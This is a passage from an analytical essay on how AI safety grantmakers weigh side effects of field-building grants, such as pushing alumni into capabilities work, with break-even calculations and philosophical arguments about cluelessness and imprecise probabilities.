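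A reader can dispute an estimate of a quarter, but not a phrase as vague as "some concerns". But Parikh gave one figure for all three problems, so readers can't tell how much he thought the extra influence mattered. If the chance that the workshop would happen anyway halved its value, and the shifting of money halved it again, influence had no effect on his figure. If those two problems left three-quarters of the value, influence must have removed two-thirds of what remained. Three separate guesses would have made this clear and taken him only a few more minutes.

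When Gleave assessed the Oxford student, he preferred ten researchers who each produce 1.1 units of research to eleven who each produce one, although the total is the same. He argued that a larger field spends more time on communication, and that its reputation, which affects who joins next, depends partly on its average member. We can infer from this that an extra researcher does some harm to the rest of the field, but not how much. To cancel out her own unit of work, the newcomer would have to reduce the output of each of the ten others by 0.1 units.

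Gleave never measured this effect, but it still influenced how much he was prepared to pay, because he didn't need an exact figure to set a price. He expected $20,000 a year to give the student two to eight more productive hours a week, which works out to $50 to $200 an hour. He would very happily pay $50 for an hour of a typical junior safety researcher's time, would lean against paying $200, and would pay slightly more for people already in the field.

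### Conditions and confusions

Funders can also respond to a possible harm by attaching a condition, but the condition has to fit the harm. One example, not in the table, comes from the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Fellowship, which helped people start projects aimed at the long-term future. One fellow, Josh Jacobson, asked for $106,000 to research practical ways to make people in this line of work safer and more productive, such as cleaner air or earthquake preparation.

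Jonas Vollmer, who explained the decision, saw two ways this could backfire. Organisations might spend too much time on tiny risks, and detailed reports about danger might make their staff anxious. To illustrate the first, he guessed that an earthquake in San Francisco had a 2% chance of happening each year and would kill 0.03% of the population, and that 30% of those deaths were preventable. That gives a preventable risk of about two in a million per person per year, which is too small to justify much staff time.

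The funders paid half the grant, $53,000, upfront and made the other half depend on a satisfactory progress report after six months. This limited how much money they could waste. It did little to address either of Vollmer's worries, because Jacobson could deliver excellent reports on time and still frighten people or persuade them to buy equipment they didn't need. The funders could have tested for those harms by asking a few organisations what they had changed and how long it had taken.

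In another grant Habryka recommended, Skyler Crossman received $22,000 to support meetups for readers of the blog *Astral Codex Ten*. Habryka wanted the field to draw on more than one community, especially after FTX collapsed. His main doubt, which he hadn't settled when he recommended the grant, was about paying organisers to produce recruits when people mostly go to these meetups to talk about interesting ideas and make friends. Such funding gives organisers a reason to mislead attendees, and a healthy local group may never form.

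He wrote that he "didn't really resolve this confusion" and went ahead mostly because the grant was relatively small. This is reasonable for a single payment, since $22,000 is unlikely to corrupt many friendships. The pressure would come from renewals, once organisers depend on the money and know what the funder counts as success.

### What the fund published about rejections

The best evidence of how a funder weighs harm would be the grants it turned down because of harm, but almost nobody writes about them. Linch (2023), in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, described some from work at the Long-Term Future Fund. Linch wrote the post to warn new donors that when no established funder has paid for a fairly well-known project, there is sometimes a good reason. Linch anonymised the cases heavily and switched some details, which protects applicants but prevents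 readers from checking whether the rejections were fair.

Linch also explained why such accounts are rare. The fund may hold private information that it can't share. Writing up a rejection takes time, angers people and can look like an attack on somebody with less power. Other funders often don't ask, and they may treat one team's subjective judgement as settled. Promising people might also not apply if they expected the fund to spread negative information about them.

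Someone at Manifund replied that the examples had made them somewhat more inclined to check with other funders, but doubted that Manifund would want to devote significant resources to the problem. They thought grants aimed at the long-term future were more like seed investments than admissions to a selective university. A seed investor can back 99 failures to find one enormous success, whereas a selective university has to avoid admitting weak students because its reputation, and what students learn from one another, depend on the average student.

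A funder who agrees will write less about the community and its reputation, because the comparison leaves both out. The comparison works better for a grant to a lone researcher than for one to a training programme, where students affect one another.

The fund also published several lists of borderline applications to show donors what an extra donation would buy. *The grant decision boundary* is a fictionalised list of grants that the fund narrowly accepted or rejected over six months, and it followed similar posts in August and November 2023. The fund would have supported a project on such a list if the project had been slightly better or the fund had had slightly more money. Readers can therefore learn from the lists how useful a project has to be, but very little about which projects the fund considered dangerous.

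One manager was more direct in an online exchange about a rejection. He opposed funding people on talent alone because much of a grant's impact comes from its effect on the surrounding field, where low-quality work lowers the standard and attracts more of the same. Although this view apparently helped to decide an application, it is on record only because someone pressed him for an answer.

### Why an omission proves little

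Several of the fund's practices kept harms out of its published explanations. The manager most excited about a grant usually wrote it up, so a sceptical colleague's worries could easily go unrecorded. Grantees read their reports before publication. The fund could send applicants who disliked publicity to a private donor instead. In 2021, public reports became optional, as Bergal and colleagues announced.

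Letting grantees comment can also add information. Solomon Sia received a grant to look for ways to improve American rules on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Linch Zhang, who assessed the grant, thought that for such work a link to effective altruism had been a mild advantage with officials in 2022 but was a moderate liability by 2023. Sia and his collaborator still considered it an advantage, and the published version includes their view.

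Managers said that only a small minority of the applicants who asked for privacy did so to keep dangerous information secret. More often, applicants didn't want the public to know of their links to effective altruism or to work on extinction risk. Between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, asked the fund to publish no report. Because some applicants worry about their reputation, the published rationales leave out some grants that might have shown readers how grants affect reputation.

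Sometimes a manager had little reasoning of her own to publish because others would choose the projects. In late 2020, the fund promised up to $200,000 for projects from the entrepreneurship fellowship before anyone knew what the projects would be. Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund by the time it reported this in 2021, felt comfortable with the promise because she trusted the committee of grantmakers who would choose them. The committee may have discussed harm at length, but only after the fund had made the promise, so that discussion wasn't among her reasons.

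Suppose a manager considers capabilities work in half of her grants, and mentions it in a fifth of the write-ups for which she has considered it. If one write-up leaves it out, the chance that she considered it falls only from 50% to 44%. But if managers had considered it for all 18 grants in the table and mentioned it a fifth of the time, the chance of 18 omissions would be about 2%. If they mentioned it only one time in 20, the chance would be 40%. (This treats the write-ups as independent, which they aren't, since the same few people wrote most of them.)

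The dashes together are therefore stronger evidence than any one of them, and they make it unlikely that managers often weighed capabilities work and were also willing to write about it. Politeness can't fully explain the dashes, because Habryka publicly doubted the quality of the camp's research and Parikh publicly doubted Conjecture's leaders. But the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, whose managers had also worked on these grants, lists speeding up AI among its main concerns when screening applications. Projects that failed such a screen would have no write-up, and managers might see no need to mention the concern for projects that passed.

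The managers also had little data on what grantees went on to do. In 2023, a donor asked what proportion of people funded to learn new skills were doing valuable work in the field several years later. The fund had published no answer, but it had made a few light internal checks, which it found encouraging, and planned a proper review with outside help. Without better data, a manager could have written only that some of these grantees might go into capabilities work.

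### Less detail as the fund grew

In April 2019, the Long-Term Future Fund published its reasoning while the grants were still recommendations awaiting checks by the Centre for Effective Altruism. A reader who knew something damaging about a project could in principle have spoken up before it was funded. By 2021, the fund was publishing its reasoning after making its decisions, though it still wrote several paragraphs or more about most of the 27 grants in its May report.

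Applications rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. For the sixteen months to April 2023, managers wrote longer explanations of about 15 grants. Nearly all the others got one line each, including almost a hundred from the first half of 2022. Readers couldn't see them until mid-2023, when some of the decisions were about eighteen months old.

One of these lines records $234,121 for a trial of a London organisation that aimed to multiply the number of AI safety researchers by ten. Coming close to that goal would have changed the field more than any programme in the table, yet the published explanation is shorter than the one for the $22,000 spent on meetups. A $250,000 grant to an anonymous organiser for a large conference also has only a one-line explanation. The managers presumably investigated grants of this size in some depth, but readers cannot tell what they thought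 might go wrong.

Writing public explanations leaves grant managers less time to evaluate applications. Ozzie Gooen, a guest manager in 2021, estimated that he needed ten hours to evaluate a typical $20,000 project well enough to fund it. If a careful public explanation takes another three hours, a manager who writes one for every grant can assess about a quarter fewer applications. A fund could write long explanations only for projects that might affect many other people, and give grants for equipment and tuition a one-line entry.

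Larger funders haven't necessarily explained more about possible harms than smaller ones. Open Philanthropy published a long account of its 2017 grant to OpenAI but didn't discuss whether the grant might speed up AI development, which it could have covered in a few hundred more words.

### Letting an outsider read the file

A funder can let an independent evaluator read its private reasoning instead of publishing it. The grantmaker Longview Philanthropy did this when Giving What We Can (2023), which advises donors, evaluated Longview's fund for reducing catastrophic risks. Longview shared internal documents, including the reasoning behind a selection of grants. Giving What We Can then recommended the fund and planned to give it half the budget of one of Giving What We Can's own funds.

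This confirms that at least one funder keeps written reasons that the public doesn't see. The reviewer also has a motive to look for weaknesses, since it is about to commit its own donors' money. A reviewer with this access could publish how many of the files discussed each kind of harm without embarrassing any grantee. Picking the files at random would be better, because a funder asked for examples will tend to hand over its best work.

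Outside checks on single grants can be much less thorough. When the Long-Term Future Fund gave $33,000 to an anonymous safety researcher in 2021, it asked Daniel Ziegler of OpenAI for a second opinion. He thought the grant looked "pretty solid". A competent person's approval is some evidence in the grant's favor, but a donor can't tell from it whether he was asked about harm.

### Bergal's appendix

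Bergal names three harms in the appendix to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*: misrepresented ideas, alienated sympathisers and empowered bad actors. She and other grantmakers already knew of these harms, and the Long-Term Future Fund's managers and applicants had raised all three about particular grants years earlier. The camp's organisers worried about driving away capable people, and Parikh worried about strengthening a company whose leaders he doubted.

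Bergal wrote about misrepresentation in 2021, when she assessed a $71,500 grant for an online course by the economist Anton Korinek. The course began with automation and economic growth and went on to more speculative effects of advanced AI. She wrote that such a course might distort longtermism, the view that improving the far future is especially important, to appeal to more people. This could put off people who would have agreed with the real ideas and attract others who didn't understand them. She thought this unlikely because Korinek presented concepts carefully. She had skimmed his materials and watched parts of his lectures without noticing anything obviously inaccurate.

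Neither assessment includes a number, but the 2021 one is much easier to test because anyone could watch the lectures and decide whether Korinek was careful. The appendix covers a whole field, and in it she reassures readers that most efforts by "thoughtful, high-context individuals" will be very positive in expectation. That depends on who qualifies. Bankman-Fried, the one person she names as having done substantial harm, was prominent in effective altruism, so knowing the community well is evidently not enough.

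Bergal invites readers who disagree about the overall balance to talk to her in person, so she may have a fuller answer than the one she published. Her team could share some of it with donors by writing about a few large grants each year as she once wrote about Korinek's course, giving the most likely harm, the reason for accepting it, and what would change her mind.

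## Reasons for leaving an effect out, and how to test them

No evaluator can estimate every consequence of a grant. Evaluators usually leave an effect out because they think it is small, about the same for every grant, offset by an opposite effect, as likely to be good as bad, impossible to measure, or someone else's job to count. Each reason is sometimes right, and to tell when, an evaluator has to know how large an error it would take to change her decision.

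### How large would the effect have to be?

Suppose the organisers of a fellowship want $3 million, and it will produce 30 additional safety researchers. The funder would pay up to $150,000 for each, so 20 researchers would be enough to justify the grant. The harms she has left out can therefore be worth up to ten researchers without changing her decision. In general:

break-even value = additional researchers − (cost ÷ the most she would pay for each)

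A funder only needs to judge whether the harm could outweigh the value of ten researchers, not estimate its size. Suppose the fellowship has 100 fellows and leads ten of them into capabilities work they wouldn't otherwise have done. At an offset ratio of 10, those ten cancel the value of one researcher. The ratio would have to be below 1 to reverse the decision, so a funder who thinks it is between 5 and 100 can approve the grant without a more precise estimate.

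A borderline fellowship might also cost $3 million and have 100 fellows, but produce only 22 additional researchers. Its break-even value is two. If it leads ten fellows into capabilities work, an offset ratio of 5 is enough to cancel the margin. A funder who doesn't know whether the ratio is nearer 3 or 30 therefore can't tell whether to make this grant.

Other harms also reduce the margin. Suppose each fellow costs other causes $5,000 on average, and the expected cost of a scandal is $75,000. These costs total $575,000, or 3.8 researchers at $150,000 each, assuming the funder minds a dollar lost to other causes as much as a dollar of her own budget. Adding one researcher for capabilities work brings the total to 4.8. The stronger fellowship is still well worth funding, but the borderline one's net value falls to 17.2 researchers, which is below the bar.

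For an unlikely but very large harm, the funder can calculate a break-even probability instead. If an alumnus who founded an AI company would cancel out the good done by 200 safety researchers, the stronger fellowship is worth funding as long as the chance of producing such a founder is below 5%. For the borderline fellowship, that chance must be below 1%.

Omitted benefits can also reverse a decision. A funder would reject a $3 million fellowship that would produce only 17 additional researchers, but that would be a mistake if its alumni also started organisations worth more than three researchers. The funder should also repeat the test with a pessimistic estimate of the direct effect, because the original estimate of additional researchers may be too high. If the stronger fellowship produces 24, its break-even value is four rather than ten.

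### The effect is small

An evaluator with half a day for a grant should focus on whatever could change her answer, which for most reading groups doesn't include the side effects. She can safely leave an effect out if she can put an upper limit on it that is well below the break-even value.

Comparing the effect with the total benefit is a common mistake. A harm worth three researchers is 10% of the stronger fellowship's benefit and 14% of the borderline one's, but it changes the decision only for the borderline fellowship. Small effects also add up. If an evaluator ignores seven harms because each is worth only 1.5 researchers, the total is 10.5 researchers, which is more than the stronger fellowship's margin.

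Some people think distant effects must be small because effects fade with time. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart compared them to ripples on a pond. Greaves rejects this in *Cluelessness* (2016). If she helps an old lady across the road, both of them get home slightly later and delay other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which child is conceived. Everything that child and its descendants do is then a consequence of helping the old lady.

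Field-builders have a particular reason to agree with Greaves, because the multiplier argument depends on effects that grow as recruits bring in more recruits.

### It is about the same for every grant

If a funder has set aside a fixed sum for fellowships and every fellowship does the same harm per dollar, she can choose between them without estimating the harm. But she may need the estimate to decide whether any of them is worth funding. Suppose three fellowships cost $3 million each, and each must be worth at least 20 researchers to be worth funding. Subtracting the same harm from each wouldn't change their order, but it could bring some of them below 20.

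| Fellowship | Researchers, no harm counted | After a harm worth 4 to each | After a harm worth 12 to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 26 | 18 |
| B | 25 | 21 | 13 |
| C | 22 | 18 | 10 |

A is best and C is worst in every column. The funder should pay for all three if she counts no harm, only two if each does harm worth four researchers, and none if each does harm worth 12.

This reason therefore works only when the money has to go to fellowships. Most funders could pay for research instead, or save the money. The reason is especially weak when someone argues, as Bergal does, that field-building in general is a better use of money or talent than direct work, because a harm that all field-building programmes share could change that comparison.

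It also matters whether the harm is equal per dollar, per participant or per grant. An equal harm per dollar preserves the order of the programmes, but an equal harm per participant or per grant can change it. The summer course, for example, fell below the Atlas Fellowship when the harm was set at 0.1 QARYs per participant. To see the effect of an equal harm per grant, suppose a $1 million programme produces ten researchers and a $4 million one produces 36. The smaller programme is better value, with ten researchers per million dollars compared with nine. If each programme also does harm worth three researchers, the smaller one is left with seven per million dollars and the larger one with about eight.

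Some Long-Term Future Fund managers compared applications with a benchmark grant they considered only just worth making. If an application and the benchmark grant have the same unexamined side effects, the manager will still pick the better one, but the benchmark grant may not have been worth making.

### Good and bad side effects cancel

An evaluator might expect the good and bad effects of hundreds of alumni to cancel out. For example, one alumnus might join a pretraining team while another exposes a company's wrongdoing.

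Greaves explains why side effects usually won't cancel out. If each of 100 alumni has an independent side effect worth +1 or −1, with equal chances, the total will typically be about 8 away from zero. With 10,000 alumni, it will typically be about 80 away. The total's typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of people, even though the average per person gets closer to zero.

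The evaluator can still leave these effects out, for a different reason. Before the fellowship starts, a total of +8 is exactly as likely as −8, so the expected value is zero. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless. Helping the old lady might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but it is equally plausible that not helping her would. Similarly, a fellow who moves to Berkeley may take a room that a virologist would otherwise have rented. This could cause a disaster or prevent one, and nothing about the fellowship makes either more likely.

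Evaluators who say that side effects cancel usually mean that known benefits, such as new organisations, make up for known harms, such as alumni in capabilities jobs. They seldom mean that the effects cancel by accident, as they do here. The known benefits and harms may balance, but nobody can know that without rough estimates of both. If 60% of the 100 side effects were bad instead of half, the expected total would be −20. An evaluator who believes that the two sides balance should therefore write down her estimate of each.

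### Nobody knows whether the effect is good or bad

Most of the disputed side effects are cases of what Greaves calls complex cluelessness. We have some reasons to think that one option's unforeseeable consequences would be substantially better than the alternative's, and others to think they would be substantially worse, and it is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

Her main example is a charity that gives out bednets against malaria. The standard estimate of its value counted only the deaths it prevents among children under five. But a child who survives adds to the population, may have children of her own, and can affect how many children other people have. There are serious arguments on both sides about whether a larger population is good or bad, and the effect in either direction might be larger than the benefit to the child.

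A fellowship that supplies staff to AI companies has the same structure. It might strengthen the most careful company, or it might speed up a race that no company can run safely. These two arguments rest on different facts about companies, governments and technology, whereas the two stories about the dictator are mirror images of each other. Greaves sees no plausible principle by which we should consider a claim 50% likely just because the arguments about it are inconclusive.

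The answer such a principle gives depends on how the evaluator describes the possibilities. If the evaluator lists two, that the fellowship speeds up AI or that it doesn't, equal chances give 50% for speeding it up. Splitting the second possibility into slowing AI down and making no difference lowers that to 33%.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a reply to Greaves, argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a more serious problem than she believes. If so, cluelessness might be a problem even in the rented room example. But both sides would agree that evaluators can't treat the effect of staffing AI companies as zero just because they don't know its sign.

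### Using a range of probabilities

Anthony DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk argues in *Should you go with your best guess?* (2025) that we should sometimes decline to judge whether one outcome is more likely than another, less likely, or just as likely. Philosophers often represent this state of mind with a range of probabilities instead of a single number.

Suppose a funder thinks the stronger fellowship's effect on AI companies is worth either +50 or −50 researchers, with a 30% to 60% chance of being good. The effect's expected value is −20 at 30% and +10 at 60%. Without this effect, the fellowship clears the bar by ten, so including it puts the fellowship between ten below the bar and 20 above it. The break-even probability is 40%, which is inside the funder's range. If her range had been 45% to 60%, she could have approved the grant without narrowing it further.

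One more researcher would lower the break-even probability only from 40% to 39%. That is still well inside the range, so the extra researcher would not settle the choice, whereas a small advantage would if the two options were exactly equal.

Greaves considers several rules for choosing in this position. The most permissive rule allows an option unless another is better at every probability in the range, so the funder may approve the fellowship or refuse it. The strictest allows an option only if no other is better at any probability in the range, so both approving and refusing are wrong. Under a third rule, it is indeterminate whether either choice is allowed. She finds this rule more promising because it best fits the discomfort people feel about such decisions. But she also notes that people face similar problems when they choose a job or decide whether to have children, and most manage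 without much distress.

DiGiovanni thinks the difficulty goes beyond the effects that evaluators have listed, because many consequences haven't occurred to anyone. Someone assessing early talks and essays on AI risk in 2010, for example, would probably not have listed the founding of OpenAI. DiGiovanni doubts that we can assume the unknown effects cancel out. A newly discovered consideration doesn't come with an equal and opposite one, so we had no good reason to think that the considerations still unknown before the discovery were exactly balanced.

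He applies this to capacity-building as a whole. Recruiting people who share one's values can harm those values if it draws attention to dangerous technology, or if the recruits back a policy that makes things worse. He concludes that we can't say whether such work is better or worse than the alternatives, judged by its effects on everyone for all time. If he is right, the doubt applies to the 30 additional researchers as well as to the side effects, so a funder can't use his argument to ignore capabilities work while still counting the safety research as a benefit.

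### Setting aside what one is clueless about

In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), including DiGiovanni, propose a way to choose despite this. They would set aside the people for whom we can't say which option is better and decide based on everyone else.

In their example, a donor chooses between bednets and a charity that grants wishes to very ill children. The bednets are worth 10 to a child who would otherwise get malaria, and the wish is worth 1 to the child who receives it. Future people lose 100 if the world runs out of resources and gain 50 if it doesn't. The chance of running out is 30% if the donor pays for the wish, but anywhere from 30% to 80% if she buys bednets, because a larger population might use more resources. The total expected value is 6 for the wish and between −60 and 15 for the bednets. If the donor sets aside the effects on future people,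 she compares 10 with 1 and buys the bednets.

The rule can favour the worse option if we apply it to people one at a time. Suppose option A gives 20 to one of two people, while option B gives 10 to the other and 1 to a third person. If we have no idea which of the two would get the 20, we can't say which option is better for either of them. Setting them both aside leaves only the third person, who prefers B, the worse option. Kollin and colleagues therefore favour using the largest groups for which the answer is clear. The two people together are certain to get 20 from A and 10 from B, so they count as a group.

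For a fellowship, the rule would count the effects on the fellows, who get a stipend and training, and probably on the patients who lose an outbreak modeller. If the funder really is clueless about how the fellowship affects everyone whose fate depends on how advanced AI turns out, the rule would leave those people out. But they are the people the safety research is meant to protect, so the rule removes the fellowship's main benefit along with the harm from capabilities work. Few funders would pay $3 million for the remaining effects.

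An evaluator could try to keep the benefit by leaving out effects instead of people. She might treat "trains safety researchers" and "staffs AI companies" as separate effects and leave out only the second. But if she treated both as parts of a single effect, "changes the risk from AI", she would have to leave out both. Her verdict on the fellowship would therefore depend on how she grouped its effects, and it isn't clear what would make one grouping right.

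Kollin and colleagues accept that their approach favours helping people in the near term. They are responding partly to Greaves and William MacAskill, who doubted that a reasonable estimate of the lives saved by work on AI risk could be as low as 0.001 per $100. At that rate, a $3 million fellowship would save 30 lives. Kollin and colleagues think Greaves and MacAskill are too confident, because attempts to prevent a disaster can backfire in many ways, including some that nobody has thought of.

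### A funder still has to act

The usual reply to arguments about cluelessness is that a funder should act on her best guess, because she is no better at predicting the distant effects of refusing a grant than those of making it. If she refuses, the $3 million will go somewhere else or stay in the bank while AI companies continue their work.

Elga (2010) gives this reply some support in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*. He uses a series of bets to argue that a perfectly rational person always has exact probabilities. To see how such an argument can work, suppose someone offers the funder a bet that wins her $60 if a fellowship turns out to do good and loses her $40 if it doesn't. He then offers a second bet that wins her $60 if the fellowship doesn't do good and loses her $40 if it does. If she takes both, she is certain to gain $20. With any exact probability, she would find at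 least one of the bets attractive. With a range from 10% to 90%, she might turn down both and miss the certain $20.

She could avoid this by considering the two bets together. Kollin and colleagues give a similar answer to the related objection that their rule could lead someone through a series of trades that leaves her worse off. They would have her assess whole plans and rule out any that are clearly worse than another. So the argument from bets shows that people with ranges have to plan ahead, but doesn't clearly show that they need exact probabilities.

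A critic of DiGiovanni objects, more practically, that unknown possibilities affect every decision. For example, a sandwich might kill you in a way you have never thought of, but you eat it anyway. DiGiovanni replies that all reasonable sets of probabilities lead to the same decision about the sandwich, but not about the far future. The critic doubts that anyone can know this about possibilities they haven't thought of, and expects unknown effects to balance out on average.

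The critic seems right that funders can't avoid making some best guess, and DiGiovanni seems right that this guess can be too fragile to deserve much confidence. Funders can use the break-even test to find out how fragile it is. If a funder's whole range of probabilities is on one side of the break-even probability, she can act without choosing an exact figure. If the range extends to both sides, she should make her best guess and publish the range, so that others can see which judgement decided the grant.

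### It cannot be measured

Readers tend to remember an invented figure and forget the warning attached to it, and an evaluator who has to put a number on everything may produce nonsense. It can be more honest to use words instead of a number to describe an effect on officials' trust.

But a funder can compare an effect with a threshold without measuring it. She may have no idea how much a fellowship adds to an AI company's credibility with officials, yet still be confident that the harm is smaller than losing ten safety researchers. If she isn't confident, her decision depends on the effect, and if she approves the grant without mentioning it, she is implicitly assuming that the harm is below the threshold.

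Evaluators should also hold benefits to the standard of evidence they require for harms. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 models and Bergal's comparison of field-building with direct work both rest largely on guesses, which were reasonable because the alternative was to say nothing useful. Evaluators should therefore include guesses about harm when they are made with the same care.

People sometimes say an effect can't be measured when nobody has tried to measure it. Before accepting this reason for leaving the effect out, a funder can ask what information would help and how much it would cost. If a $10,000 study has a 5% chance of stopping the funder from wasting $500,000, it is worth $25,000 on average.

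### It is someone else's responsibility

Alumni are adults who choose their own jobs, and AI companies decide what to build. If an alumnus helps train a dangerous model, it would be unfair to blame the people who funded his twelve-week program in Berkeley.

Alumni choose their own jobs, which is a good reason not to blame the funder for harm they do, but she is trying to predict what will happen if she makes the grant. Alumni who go into safety work also choose their jobs, and she counts their research as a benefit of the programme. If she left out harms because they depend on alumni's free choices, she would have to leave out those benefits too.

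A better version of this reason is division of labour. A specialist can sensibly leave an effect to a colleague who understands it better, as a funder with a single-cause remit does, but only if the colleague counts the effect and can influence the decision. Suppose a fellowship's staff assume that their funder weighs capabilities work, while the funder assumes that the staff keep it low by choosing fellows carefully. Each has a sensible reason to leave it out, so nobody counts it. The funder can check with one email asking who is responsible for the estimate and what it was.

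If two funders split the cost of a fellowship, they can agree that one will investigate the side effects for both. Each should still count its share of the benefits and harms. A funder that paid half the cost and took credit for half the researchers, but counted none of the harm, would overestimate the value of its grant.

### Comparing applicants on either side of the line

The most useful missing information about alumni is what they would have done without the programme. Selective fellowships could learn much of this by comparing the later jobs of applicants they narrowly accepted with those of applicants they narrowly rejected.

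This study would be cheap. One volunteer has already classified 647 fellows from their profiles. If each profile takes ten minutes, a researcher could classify 400 people from each side of the line in about 133 hours, which would cost about $8,000 at $60 an hour. Using public profiles also avoids the need for survey responses, although some people might be misclassified because their profiles are out of date.

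The results might look like this invented example:

| Job after three years | Just admitted | Just rejected | Difference | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 75% | 45% | 30 points | 24 to 36 |
| Capabilities | 10% | 8% | 2 points | −2 to 6 |

An ordinary alumni survey would find 7.5 people in safety for each one in capabilities. The comparison's central estimate is that the fellowship added 15 safety researchers for each additional capabilities researcher. This ratio is higher because most of the people in capabilities would have gone there anyway. The comparison can't rule out that the fellowship kept a few people out of capabilities, or that it led three times as many into it as the central estimate suggests.

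This would be precise enough for many decisions. With 100 fellows, the programme in the table adds about 30 safety researchers, like the stronger fellowship, and at most about six capabilities researchers. Those six would use up a margin of ten only if the offset ratio were below 0.6. They would use up a margin of two at a ratio of 3, so the funder of a programme with that margin would want a larger sample.

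The comparison measures the effect only on borderline applicants, and the effect on the strongest ones may differ. They might have found safety jobs without help, in which case the fellowship adds less than the table suggests, or they might gain more from a good mentor. Some rejected applicants will also have joined other fellowships, so the study would estimate what this programme adds when the others already exist. Its funder needs that estimate, but it would understate the effect of fellowships as a whole.

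The comparison also leaves out people who never applied. If a company gains credibility, a mentor has less time for existing fellows, or a scandal hurts other projects, the effects reach both groups of applicants or neither, so the comparison misses them. It also counts jobs, so the funder would still need an offset ratio to convert two additional capabilities researchers into an amount of harm.

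MATS mentors choose applicants partly on qualities that no score records, so the people they narrowly reject may differ from those they accept. A programme could instead compare applicants just above and below an earlier cut-off, such as the test score needed for an interview. But if passing that cut-off raises the chance of a place by only 20 percentage points, the analyst has to multiply the difference in outcomes by five to estimate the effect of attending, which also multiplies the error by five.

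A lottery would give a cleaner answer. Suppose a fellowship runs three cohorts a year, and its mentors agree that 80 applicants are about equally good for the last 40 places in each cohort. Choosing among them at random would be no less fair than arguing over tiny differences, and in just over three years it would produce groups of 400 accepted and 400 rejected applicants to compare. The programme should ask all applicants for permission to follow their careers when they first apply, because the people it rejects will be much harder to reach later.
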